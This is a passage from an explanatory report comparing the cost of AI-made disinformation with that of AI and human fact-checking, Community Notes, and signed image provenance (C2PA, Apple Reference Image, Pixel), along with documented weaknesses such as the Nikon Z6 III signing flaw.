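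The gap between these prices and 18 cents is smaller than it seems. Spread over 10 to 20 claims, 18 cents is only 1 to 2 cents per claim, and it includes search fees. Chen and colleagues count only the AI model's costs, and the $1 figure for ClaimCheck appears to do the same. At 2.5 cents per search, a single search would more than triple ClaimCheck's price.

The cheap verdicts are also wrong about a quarter of the time. ClaimCheck scored 76.4% on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection that professional fact-checkers had already judged. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. Some of the apparent mistakes probably come from inconsistent labels. "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" is labelled refuted, while "Joe Biden said he wants to ban fracking in the US" is labelled as having conflicting evidence. Putta and colleagues think labels like these may cap any system's score near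 80%.

Checking claims on the open web seems to be harder. The AFP-guided agents got their 74% to 75% on AVeriTeC by searching a fixed store of documents. They scored 47% to 63%, depending on the model, when they searched the live web to check a different set of 199 claims. None of these tests used today's strongest models, which would probably do better and cost more.

### What people cost

People check claims more slowly. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 participants used AI tools to help them check a data-heavy article. They took an average of 24 minutes to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes each. At $30 an hour, each verdict costs $2, which is 200 times ClaimCheck's price.

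Professional fact-checking is a different job from the one those participants did, and it involves several people. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes the routine at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. The director approves the claim for checking, and a researcher contacts experts and occasionally the speaker. A fact-checker then questions the draft until satisfied with it, and the whole team discusses the verdict.

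Good figures for how many hours checking takes are hard to find. Jeff Yates spent three days on the pineapple importer's video, but that case is probably not typical. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared. That figure measures the delay, not the time spent working.

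The 39 fact-checking organisations in *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of published fact-checks, together published little more than 20,000 checks in their busiest year. Such organisations are unlikely to expand soon, since 76% of those in Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) called their finances vulnerable or in crisis.

### A million false articles

A forger could have Grok write a million false articles for about $1,300. Checking them all with the agent would cost $216,000. If a professional needed one eight-hour day per article, at $30 an hour, the checking would cost $240 million. The 39 organisations would need about 50 years to do it.

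This assumes that every article needs its own check. If n articles tell the same false story, the checker can investigate it once and then only has to recognise the others. The cost per article becomes

C/n + m,

where C is the cost of a full check and m is the cost of recognising a repeat. To estimate m, suppose a program has already found the most similar story on file, and a small AI model only has to decide whether the two match. That means reading perhaps 600 tokens (words or parts of words). At GPT-4o-Mini's price of 15 cents per million tokens, m is about 0.01 cents.

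If the million articles tell only 1,000 different stories, the full checks cost $216 and the matching about $100. The total, roughly $320, is a quarter of what the forger spent. Checking and forging cost the same when each story appears in about 180 articles.

Sharing the result among readers saves even more. If each article had 100 readers and every reader's agent checked it from scratch, checking would cost $21.6 million. With one shared verdict, the cost stays at about $320, plus the cost of showing people the result.

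### When most items are true

Every article in that example was false. A checker on a real news site or social network has to find a few false items among many true ones, so even with a low rate of false alarms it can flag many true items as false.

Take a million items, of which 1% are false, and a checker that catches 95% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones:

| | Flagged | Passed |
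|---|---|---|
| 10,000 false items | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 true items | 49,500 | 940,500 |

Only 16% of the 59,000 flagged items are false. Reviewing each flag for four minutes would take one person about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. For nine flags in ten to be right, the checker could wrongly flag only about one true item in a thousand.

Test scores don't show this problem, because test sets consist mostly of false claims. As *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out, the claims come from fact-checkers, who pick ones that seem worth checking rather than a random sample. AVeriTeC has five refuted claims for every two supported ones. With that mix, 98% of the same checker's flags would be right.

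Long articles make false alarms more likely. The *VEX-Bench* agent failed to find support for about 4% of the claims in real articles. If these failures were independent, a site that flagged every article with at least one such claim would flag 46% of genuine articles that contained 15 claims.

Fact-checkers don't check everything, so a forger can also do damage by getting them to check fakes first. The fakes in *VEX-Bench* often name real institutions and give precise figures, which makes them look worth checking. They can take up fact-checkers' time even if nobody believes them.

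### Recognising a claim that someone has already checked

A program can easily recognise an exact copy of a claim by its hash, but a reworded copy has a different hash, so the program has to compare meanings. This is called *claim matching*, and two claims match if the same evidence or fact-check would settle both.

Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, tested small AI models on 500 pairs of claims that matched and 500 that didn't. The best combination got 96.9% right. In a real system, most pairs wouldn't match. If the system compared a new claim with 20,000 stored fact-checks and wrongly matched one in a thousand, it would produce about 20 wrong matches per claim, so it would need to narrow the list first.

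Matching claims can also contradict each other. In one pair from the test, one claim was that the television series *Friends* would stay on Netflix throughout 2019, and the other was that it would leave after 2018. The same evidence settles both, but the models labelled them a mismatch because the claims contradicted each other. A system that did match them could safely reuse the evidence, but it would have to work out the verdict again, because the old verdict would be wrong for the new claim.

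Web search already lets AI models reuse fact-checks. Putta and colleagues found that GPT-4o with web search often retrieved the fact-check that a test claim came from. They treat this as a flaw in the comparison, since ClaimCheck could use only pages published before the claim. For an ordinary user, though, finding an existing fact-check saves work. GPT-4o answered in about one second but was still right only 74.6% of the time.

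### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, attaches a check to a post so that everyone who sees the post afterwards can use it. Volunteers propose short notes and rate each other's. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system.

According to Laprevotte, X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes and Meta publishes 6%. The rate is similar for health notes. *Better with Experience* (2026) counts 48,295 on X, and raters found 10.1% of them helpful. Laprevotte also reports that X publishes notes on average 26 hours after the post. Past studies found that notes tended to appear after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened.

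Part of the delay comes from the scoring formula. X's main algorithm predicts how each person will rate a note from their general generosity and their viewpoint, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). It then looks at how far the actual ratings exceed the predictions. To be published, a note with k ratings needs an average excess of at least

0.40 × (1 + 9/k).

A note with 9 ratings needs an average of 0.80, but a note with 90 ratings needs only 0.44. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every other test in a reconstruction of the algorithm. A third of these notes had good enough ratings but too few.

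AI has made Community Notes much easier to write. X began letting AI programs propose notes in September 2025, and the number published per day has since risen by 86%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work on Community Notes, and their own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. When their AI writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, theirs was first 60% of the time. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no note from a human writer.

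People still do all the rating. A note needs about ten ratings to be published, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer than that. Miller and colleagues therefore built their AI writer to save raters' time. It drops drafts that seem unlikely to succeed and deletes a note if the first few ratings look bad. As a result, its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

Laprevotte proposes publishing notes sooner, once their ratings are at least as strong in every respect as those of five notes X has already published. In a replay of X's data, adding this rule would have published 39% more notes. Notes that were published either way appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner with the rule. But five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0% without the rule. Blocking notes would become harder, with a single account able to suppress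 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%.

### Rewording and new stories

If the matching program compares meanings, rewording a false story helps a forger little, and changing its details helps more. Showing that one hospital did not turn patients away on Monday doesn't show whether another hospital did on Tuesday. Grok can write the second story for 0.13 cents, and having the agent check it costs another 21.6 cents.

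Small changes can also turn a true story into a false one. Some prompts in *VEX-Bench* told the model to alter exactly one fact in a real article and leave the rest alone. With one of these prompts, the agent still found support for 83% of the claims in the results. A program that matched such a fake to the original article and reused the original's verdict of "true" would mislabel the fake.

Reuse is least helpful with breaking news, since nobody has checked the story yet and there may be little evidence online. Miller and colleagues report that human note writers often do well on fast-moving topics.

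How much reuse helps therefore depends on the forger's aim. Someone who wants the public to believe that a particular minister took a bribe has to keep making the same accusation, and one good check can cover every version of it. But a forger who only wants to exhaust the checkers can invent a new story each time, which makes n equal to 1 and brings the bill for a million articles back up to $216,000.

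## What can a signature on a photo or document prove?

Fact-checkers have to start again with each new false story, but software that checks a signed photograph does the same small amount of work whatever the picture shows. It tests the file and the signer's key. This takes so little work because it answers a much narrower question than fact-checking does.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

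Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a warehouse fire with a camera that supports C2PA, the industry standard for signed provenance, and a newspaper publishes a cropped version. The file goes through these steps:

1. The camera processes the sensor's readings into a JPEG file.
2. It computes a hash of the file, skipping the space where the manifest will go, because a hash can't cover a block that has to contain that same hash.
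3. It writes the manifest, which holds the hash and a set of statements, such as the camera model, the time and that a camera captured the picture.
4. It signs the manifest with its private key and attaches it to the file, along with the certificate for the matching public key.
5. A picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. The file no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing program writes a second manifest. This one holds a hash of the new version, a list of the edits and the camera's original manifest, and the program signs it with its own key.
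6. A reader's software checks the published file.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, divides the last step into three parts. The software first looks for a signed manifest. It then checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate is valid and on a list of trusted signers. Finally it hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

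The list matters because anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a manifest that names a famous newspaper. Since 2025, C2PA has vetted products and certification authorities and published the names of those that pass.

The check is still incomplete, because the camera's manifest contains a hash of the uncropped file and the reader has only the cropped one. The reader's software can confirm that the camera signed the manifest, but not that the published picture came from the uncropped file. For that, the reader has to trust the editing program and whoever controlled it.

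### What a valid result means

If all three parts of the check succeed, the reader knows that the holder of a particular key made these statements about this exact file. The statements may still be false. Young and colleagues point out that a manifest can contain "arbitrary attestations" even if nobody has changed the file since it was signed.

Some statements in a manifest are more reliable than others. An editing program that crops a photo should record the crop correctly, since it did the cropping itself, unless somebody tampered with the program. The recorded time comes from the camera's clock, which the photographer may have set wrongly. If the photographer typed "arson" into the caption field, the signature covers that word too, even if it was only a guess.

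C2PA also works with PDF and Office files. A signature on a document can come close to settling whether the content is true if the signer was in a position to know. A university decides who holds its degrees, so someone with a degree certificate signed by the university almost certainly has the degree. A bank's signature on a statement is good evidence of the balance, because the bank keeps the account. But the same bank's signature on a forecast of house prices shows only what the bank predicted.

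No institution decides what happened in front of a lens. Knowing that a real camera took the picture would help, but ordinary signing software can't prove even that.

### Why signing software can't tell where pixels came from

A signing program receives a file or a stream of numbers from another part of the computer. The numbers can be identical whether they come from a lens, an AI model or a "virtual camera" (a program that feeds prepared video to other programs as if it were a webcam).

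Keeping the signing key in a protected chip doesn't reliably prevent its misuse. According to Young and colleagues, such chips can stop a thief from copying the key but do little to stop another program on the same computer from using it. The owner of a PC can usually modify or replace any program on it, including the one that writes the manifests. Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results aren't feasible when a conventional offline device adds the provenance.

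AI companies can therefore certify that a picture is synthetic more easily than photographers can certify that one is real. A company that generates and signs a picture in its own data centre knows where the picture came from, and outsiders can't easily interfere with the machines.

Hardware signing is meant to make up for this by moving the key closer to the image sensor. Starling Lab's *Secure Enclave Signing* describes the ideal as a processor inside the camera that never reveals its keys and signs only data that arrives by a fixed route. Leica, Sony and Nikon have worked on C2PA cameras that keep their keys in hardware, according to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*.

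Raw sensor data isn't a viewable picture, so a camera can't simply sign it and hand it to readers. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and software has to fill in the missing colours, correct for the lens and compress the result. Earlier systems sign the picture after all this. In a post on its security blog, Apple (2026) argues that with these systems an attacker could feed false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the operating system and alter the picture before the camera signs it.

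### Apple Reference Image, step by step

Apple released its alternative, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The sensor signs the raw data immediately, and Apple's servers process it later.

Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the first step takes place on the production line, where each sensor generates its own key when it first starts up. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one. Gregory has worked on trusted-camera tools at the human rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *«Apple Reference Image»* that Apple also records which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave, the phone's security processor.

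To take a reference image, the photographer switches to a special camera mode. The sensor restarts in a state where its firmware can't alter the pixels, and it signs them before the operating system receives them. Someone who has hacked the phone could still delete the picture, but any change to it would invalidate the signature.

The phone's clock can't prove when the sensor captured the picture, because the owner can change it. Instead, the phone collects a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average. The sensor signs the latest token together with the pixels, which shows that the capture wasn't earlier than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which shows that the picture existed by then. If the tokens are from 14:10 and 14:22, the sensor captured the picture between those times.

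The mode also works offline, but the range of possible times is wider. If a phone last had a connection on Monday and gets one again on Thursday, the picture could date from any time in between. According to Rechsteiner, when Apple's servers can't verify the first token, they use 31 March 2026 as the earliest date because the feature didn't exist before then.

A few facts about the picture, such as the focal length and digital zoom, come from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave signs these facts separately, and they can't change the pixels. The phone stores the pixels, tokens and signatures together as a "digital negative".

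If the photographer wants a finished picture, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple has designed so that even its own staff can't see the data on them. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers verify both signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone and are running approved software. They then do the basic processing and produce a JPEG. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's assurance that experts can examine this software to verify that it doesn't alter the negative.

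Finally, Apple signs the JPEG. All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so it doesn't reveal who took a picture. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can also verify that several images came from one iPhone. This seems to be a mistake, because one of Apple's core requirements is to prevent outsiders from doing that.

The signature combines RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, and a forger would have to break both. This looks prudent, since the weaknesses announced in December 2026 don't affect ML-DSA. But combining them protects only the final signature. A forger who could imitate a sensor and its Secure Enclave could send Apple's servers a forged negative, and they might sign it.

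### Catching and revoking fakes

Apple has two defences against that. During development, an AI model scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of output from an Apple sensor. Apple keeps the model's workings secret, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing them would help attackers. Apple can also revoke a single picture, or all the pictures from one sensor if they drift too far from what that sensor should produce.

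To do this, Apple needs a record of which pictures came from which sensor. Schneier quotes Apple as saying that this record is private and that the revocation service never has access to the images. Each viewer's device checks pictures against a list stored on the device, so nobody else learns which picture the viewer is looking at. Photographers are therefore anonymous to the public, but this also depends on Apple keeping its record secret.

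A commenter on Schneier's post suggests that someone who wanted a journalist's genuine pictures to disappear could compromise the journalist's phone and wait for Apple to revoke everything from it. Revoking individual pictures instead would help only if Apple could tell the genuine ones from the fakes.

If everything works, a reference image proves that an iPhone's sensor received this pattern of light within a certain period, but not what the light came from. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected that somebody could photograph a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the fraud analysis checks for this, although other trusted-camera apps have done so for some time. This kind of forgery requires no secret key, only a good screen and a $1,199 phone. If it goes undetected, the forger can use both again for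 more fakes until Apple revokes the sensor.

### How Google's Pixel phones differ

Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, use C2PA. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust to your images*, explain that the camera app processes a picture as usual and then signs it with a key held in the phone's security chip. Before Google issues a certificate for that key, the phone's hardware has to provide evidence, called *attestation*, that the phone is genuine and is running the real camera app on an unmodified system. Young and colleagues give attestation as one reason phones are easier to secure than PCs.

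| | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro in Reference mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone signs | The finished picture | The raw sensor data |
| Signature that readers check | One from a key used for that picture only | Apple's shared signature |
| What readers have to trust | The phone's hardware and software | The sensor and Apple's servers |
| Which pictures | Every JPEG from the camera app | Only those taken in this mode |
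| Later edits | New manifests can list them | Readers compare the edited picture with the reference image |

Apple's design is stronger against an attacker who finds an unknown flaw in the operating system. On a Pixel, such an attacker might be able to change a picture before the phone signs it. On an iPhone in Reference mode, the sensor would already have signed the pixels.

Apple's complaint that C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity is fair when photographers or newsrooms sign with their own certificates. It doesn't apply to Pixel phones, which use a new key and certificate for every picture so that outsiders can't use either to link two pictures.

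Google's approach is also more convenient because a Pixel signs ordinary photographs automatically. Someone who happens to film or photograph a crime is unlikely to have switched to a special mode first. Reference Image was not available in China at launch, and iPhones in the EU could display reference images but not capture them, according to an Apple press release (2026).

### When the manifest goes missing

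If a website removes a picture's manifest, software can sometimes recover it with a watermark or a *soft hash*, a short code computed from a simplified version of the picture so that similar pictures get similar codes. (Microsoft's report calls this a fingerprint.) Young and colleagues worked out how much confidence each combination of results would justify.

Young and colleagues assume that a company generates and signs a picture in a secure data centre, adds a watermark containing a reference number, and stores the manifest and soft hash in databases. Checking the manifest has three possible results: it is present and its hash matches the file, it is present but the hash doesn't match, or it is missing. The watermark and soft hash checks have five possible results each, which makes 75 combinations in total. Young and colleagues count 60 that could occur.

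Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence, and they come down to two situations:

- The file has a valid manifest, and the hash in it matches the file.
- The file has a valid watermark that leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Both depend on an exact match between hashes, because neither a watermark nor a soft hash can show that a file is unchanged. A good watermark survives cropping and compression, so it also survives a forger's small edit. If somebody changes the number plate on a car in a watermarked picture, the detector may still read the watermark's reference number and retrieve the genuine manifest, which describes the picture before the change. Comparing the hashes would show that the file has changed.

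Soft hashes also tolerate small edits, but they can match by accident. If two pictures count as the same when their 64-bit codes differ by at most 10 bits, two random codes would match about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through a billion pictures would find about ten wrong matches. With an exact 256-bit hash, the chance that two random values match is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Even harmless changes to a file break an exact hash match. The second situation covers a website that removes the manifest but leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If the site also recompresses the picture, the hash no longer matches and the result falls to low confidence, even though the picture looks the same.

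Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to investigators who can weigh them against other evidence. This would avoid many false assurances, but a genuine photograph forwarded through a messaging app would usually get no result. The public would have to understand that the lack of a result isn't evidence that the photograph is fake.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

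When a newspaper crops a photo or blurs a child's face, the edited file no longer matches the hash the camera signed. The newspaper could publish the signed original next to the edited version, but that would reveal the face it blurred.

A Merkle tree is enough to verify a simple crop. The camera divides the picture into tiles, hashes each tile together with a secret random number, combines the hashes into one top hash and signs it. The newspaper then publishes the tiles it wants to show, along with their random numbers, and supplies only hashes for the rest. Readers can check that the visible tiles belong to the signed picture. Because the random numbers for the hidden tiles stay secret, readers can't identify a hidden tile by guessing what it shows and hashing the guess.

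The same method works for documents. If a ministry signed a report paragraph by paragraph, a whistleblower could leave out the paragraphs that name people, and the signature would still verify the rest. But the method fails for pictures if the newspaper resizes or brightens them, because that changes every tile.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can deal with those edits. It lets someone prove that they have a piece of information with certain properties without revealing the information. Let P be the published picture, K the camera's public key and f the edit, such as "crop to this rectangle, then halve the width and height". Readers know all three. The newspaper proves that it has an original picture O and a signature s such that

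s is a valid signature on O under the key K, and f(O) = P.

Readers learn nothing about O beyond what P already shows.

To make the proof, the newspaper's computer breaks both conditions down into a very long list of small calculations that must all be correct. In many such systems, it then encodes the results much like the probabilistically checkable proofs described earlier, so the reader's software needs to test only a few places in the encoding. A hash of the encoding determines which places are tested, so the newspaper can prepare the proof in advance but can't pick the places itself. The newspaper also mixes in random numbers so that the tested places reveal nothing about the original.

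Photographs are large, which makes these proofs slow to produce. Datta, Chen and Boneh (2024) built VerITAS, a system that handles 30-megapixel pictures, or 90 megabytes of uncompressed data. Earlier systems had managed less than a tenth of that. The main difficulty is proving that the camera signed the hidden original, because the proof has to cover hashing all 90 megabytes.

| Who signed the original | Time to make the proof | Computing cost | Time to check it |
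|---|---|---|---|
| A device with little computing power, such as a camera | Just over 13 minutes | $0.54 | Under 1 second |
| A signer with more computing power, such as an AI company | Just over 3 minutes | $0.13 | Under 1 second |

The publisher bears nearly all of the cost. A newspaper that made proofs for 200 camera-signed pictures a day would spend about $108 a day, or 54 cents a picture, and need two machines running almost around the clock. A million readers could then each check a picture in under a second, without trusting the newspaper's editing software.

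A forger can't get around this with more computing power, because the proof requires a valid signature from the camera. The forger still has to steal a key, take over a camera or photograph a screen. Camera makers would also have to change the hash their cameras use, since VerITAS relies on one suited to these proofs rather than the current standard ones.

The proof also covers only whether the newspaper made the stated edit, and even a permitted edit can mislead. If the warehouse fire was a training exercise and the original picture showed instructors with clipboards, the newspaper could crop them out and still prove that it had only cropped the picture.

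## How have signed records been forged or made to mislead?

In September 2025 a photographer exploited a flaw in a Nikon camera to make it sign an AI-generated picture, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. Other attacks don't need a flaw in the camera because they mislead people with accurate records or real photographs, for example by cropping a photograph.

### The Nikon Z6 III

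Nikon introduced C2PA signing on 27 August 2025 in a software update for its Z6 III camera, the company's first product with the feature. Nikon aimed it mainly at news organisations and others whose work requires a high level of trust.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how photographer Adam Horshack got one Z6 III to sign a picture from another, which had signing turned off. The signing camera could combine a new exposure with an older picture, and it signed the combination without checking where the older picture had come from. Horshack gave it a picture from the other camera that read "Hacked by Horshack!". The signing camera added nothing visible to the result, but a public verification site accepted it.

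Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the launch. It suspended the service and apologised in a short notice, which appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

Horshack's first fake was a photograph of a screen, which any camera can take. Over the following weeks, Horshack wrote a program to convert ordinary image files into Nikon's raw format, then got the camera to sign an AI-made picture of a pug flying an airliner. This time the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI model's output, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*.

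The suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing unless its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would have removed the certificate. Later in September, Nikon told users by email that it would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch.

Even then the fakes still passed, because the common verification tools didn't check for revocation unless the user changed a setting. With the check turned on, Horshack's pictures failed. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make the check the default, and thought Nikon had done everything it could. The service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

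### What a flaw like this costs a forger

Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* calls the trick convoluted and unlikely to tempt most people, but adds that authentication has to withstand every such edge case. One person has to find the flaw, and after that each fake is cheap. If finding it costs S and each fake made with it costs v, the average cost of n fakes is

S/n + v.

Suppose the discovery and the conversion program took 100 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, the camera cost $2,700 and each fake takes another $10 of work. The first fake would cost about $12,700, but the average cost would fall to about $1,280 for ten fakes and about $23 for a thousand. Other forgers can avoid most of the upfront cost if the finder shares the method. Horshack planned to release the conversion program as open-source software because photographers could also use it for purposes such as custom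 composition grids, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

Revoking a certificate quickly limits how many fakes a forger can sign with it. If readers' software starts rejecting the certificate after ten fakes, the forger has to make nearly $1,300 from each one to break even.

Nikon's email also told honest photographers that the credentials on their existing pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". A certification authority can sometimes revoke a certificate from a particular date, so that earlier signatures still count. That would not have helped here, because the camera had the flaw from the day Nikon introduced signing, so even the earliest signatures can't show that a picture is genuine.

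S may also be falling. In *DOOM on the Nikon Z 6II camera*, Baeyens (2026), a hobbyist, describes building an emulator that runs an older Nikon's machine code on an ordinary computer, where a user can inspect its memory and hardware state. Baeyens wanted to write add-ons for the camera, but the same kind of tool would help somebody search a signing camera for mistakes, and AI agents could do some of the searching.

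### An independent analysis of C2PA

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found that Nikon's revocation problem was one of several weaknesses in the C2PA standard and in validators, the programs that check manifests. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the NSA. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

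In their reading, C2PA makes only two security claims: that a validator can detect changes to the manifest and that it can detect changes to the protected parts of the file. They add three goals that they think any such system needs. The camera and the validator should agree on when the camera signed, different validators should agree, and a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five.

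The C2PA standard makes checking for revocation optional, for privacy reasons. It only allows validators to check by asking an online service about the certificate, which reveals to the service that somebody is viewing a file signed with it. Each picture taken on a Pixel phone has its own certificate, so the request would identify the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download lists of revoked certificates, which is more private and resembles Apple's method for reference images, but C2PA forbids such lists.

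One of their examples is a Nikon-signed AI image. More than six months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Both were on C2PA's list of conforming products, and neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, although Nikon announced it in September.)

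Timestamps are also vulnerable. A trusted service can timestamp the camera's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. An honest service stamps only the current time, so the new timestamp would normally make the picture look newer than it is. Someone could use this to pass off a picture of last year's flood as this week's.

C2PA also lets a camera leave parts of a file unprotected so that the photographer can later delete private details such as the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in an unprotected part. The team changed the position in a signed picture, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without any warning.

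Other signatures fail verification when they shouldn't. A signed picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because of expired certificates, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, which is longer than the time between those two checks.

None of these attacks changes a photograph's protected pixels while keeping its original signature valid. An attacker who changes those pixels has to sign the picture again with a compromised key or camera, so failing to check for revocation is the most serious of the weaknesses.

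The certification programme didn't catch them. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, it approves products without a technical review, relying largely on what companies report about themselves. Young and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, describe the programme as transparent and as a basis for trust across the industry.

C2PA does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but it has changed the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions. Version 2.3 also introduced certificates that show how secure the signing device is, so a validator could treat a picture signed on an ordinary PC with more caution than one signed in a data centre. C2PA hasn't yet decided how to show these security levels to the public. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's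 remaining concerns.

Using the standard before it is finished can also make sense. In the U.S. Department of Defense's 2025 guidance, *Content Credentials*, the NSA and allied agencies acknowledged that the field was young but urged organisations to start preparing anyway, especially for common uses. That seems reasonable for a company labelling its own advertisements, where a failed check does little damage, but the risk is greater for a court deciding whether to admit a photograph.

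### Real photographs of false scenes

Horshack could have gotten a misleading picture signed without a software flaw, because a working camera will sign a photograph of a screen. The record that a camera took the photograph will be accurate.

Some camera makers now measure depth to make this harder. Pageau (2026), in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*, describes Camera Verify, which Sony launched on 2 December 2026 to let photographers share the results of authenticity checks as web reports. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026), the technology can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. It works only for still pictures.

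A screen is flat, while a face or a street has parts at many distances. To pass a depth test, a forger therefore has to build something with depth or fool the measurement. But posters and documents are also flat, so failing the test doesn't show that a picture is fake. Depth is also harder to measure at long range, which probably makes the test less useful for a distant explosion than for a portrait.

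Apple uses fraud analysis of the raw data. But a photograph of a screen is also the output of a camera sensor, so a model that only tests whether data came from a sensor should accept it. The model has to look for traces of the screen, such as its pixel grid, and the forger can respond by using a better screen.

Neither method detects a staged scene, because the actors and props are real. The cost of staging depends on the subject. A warehouse fire requires a warehouse, while a bruised arm requires only some make-up and a forged letter on a desk requires only a printer. AI can write the letter but can't start the fire, so a signed photograph is stronger evidence of large physical events than of small ones.

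A false caption takes no effort to write. A signed date and location can expose one common kind, the old picture reposted as news, but only if nobody can alter them, which is why the timestamp and GPS weaknesses matter. Even unaltered, a signed date and location don't help if somebody photographs a crowd leaving a football match and calls it a protest, because the date, the location and the signature could all be correct.

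### Making a genuine photograph look AI-made

A *reversal attack* manipulates provenance signals so that authentic content looks AI-made, or AI-made content looks authentic. Young and colleagues describe several as feasible scenarios, not actual incidents.

Suppose a genuine photograph shows a minister accepting an envelope full of cash. An ally of the minister opens it in an AI editing program and erases some litter from the pavement. The program signs the new version and accurately records that AI changed part of it. The ally then circulates this version, and a website shortens the record to the label "AI-modified". Many people will conclude that AI made the envelope. The minister gains what researchers call the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a guilty person gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

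This attack takes a minute and needs no technical skill, yet every signature is valid and every statement in the manifest is true. Young and colleagues suggest that verification sites show a small copy of the original picture and mark the area that changed. A reader could then see that the AI had removed some litter but had not changed the envelope.

The attacker can also leave the original unchanged and use an AI model to make a close imitation of it. Detection software correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker cites that result to discredit the original.

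A forger can also attack in the other direction, by removing the records from an AI-made picture and signing it as a camera photograph with a certificate stolen from somebody's device. Young and colleagues propose countering this by keeping the list of trusted signers up to date, which is the same defence that failed in the Nikon case.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studies files whose signed manifest conflicts with their watermark. An AI-made picture may contain a watermark that identifies it as synthetic. If somebody edits the picture in another program, that program can sign a manifest that mentions only a human edit. C2PA doesn't require the signer to disclose that AI made the picture, and the program doesn't have to look for a watermark.

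The team generated 500 pictures and added a 256-bit watermark to each with Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta. They then signed one set of copies with a manifest that disclosed the use of AI and another set with a manifest that didn't. The public Content Credentials site labelled a picture as AI-generated when it had the first manifest and as human-edited when it had the second. The site also showed a warning that the signer was unrecognised, because the team had made its own certificate. A certificate from a trusted signer would have removed that warning.

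Their solution is to compare the two signals. If the manifest is valid and doesn't mention AI, but the watermark detector finds an AI watermark, the software flags a contradiction. The detector counts a watermark as present when it recovers more than three-quarters of the 256 bits. An unmarked picture should match about half by chance. If each bit is like a coin toss, the chance that it passes the threshold is less than one in a thousand trillion.

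The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly. Of those images, 2,000 had contradictory signals, and 1,500 of these had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The lowest match among these was still about 90%.

This is a good result for careless copying, but nobody in the test tried to remove the watermarks, and the team knew exactly which watermark to look for. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that if the watermark becomes too weak to detect, only the misleading manifest remains, and the joint check finds nothing wrong.

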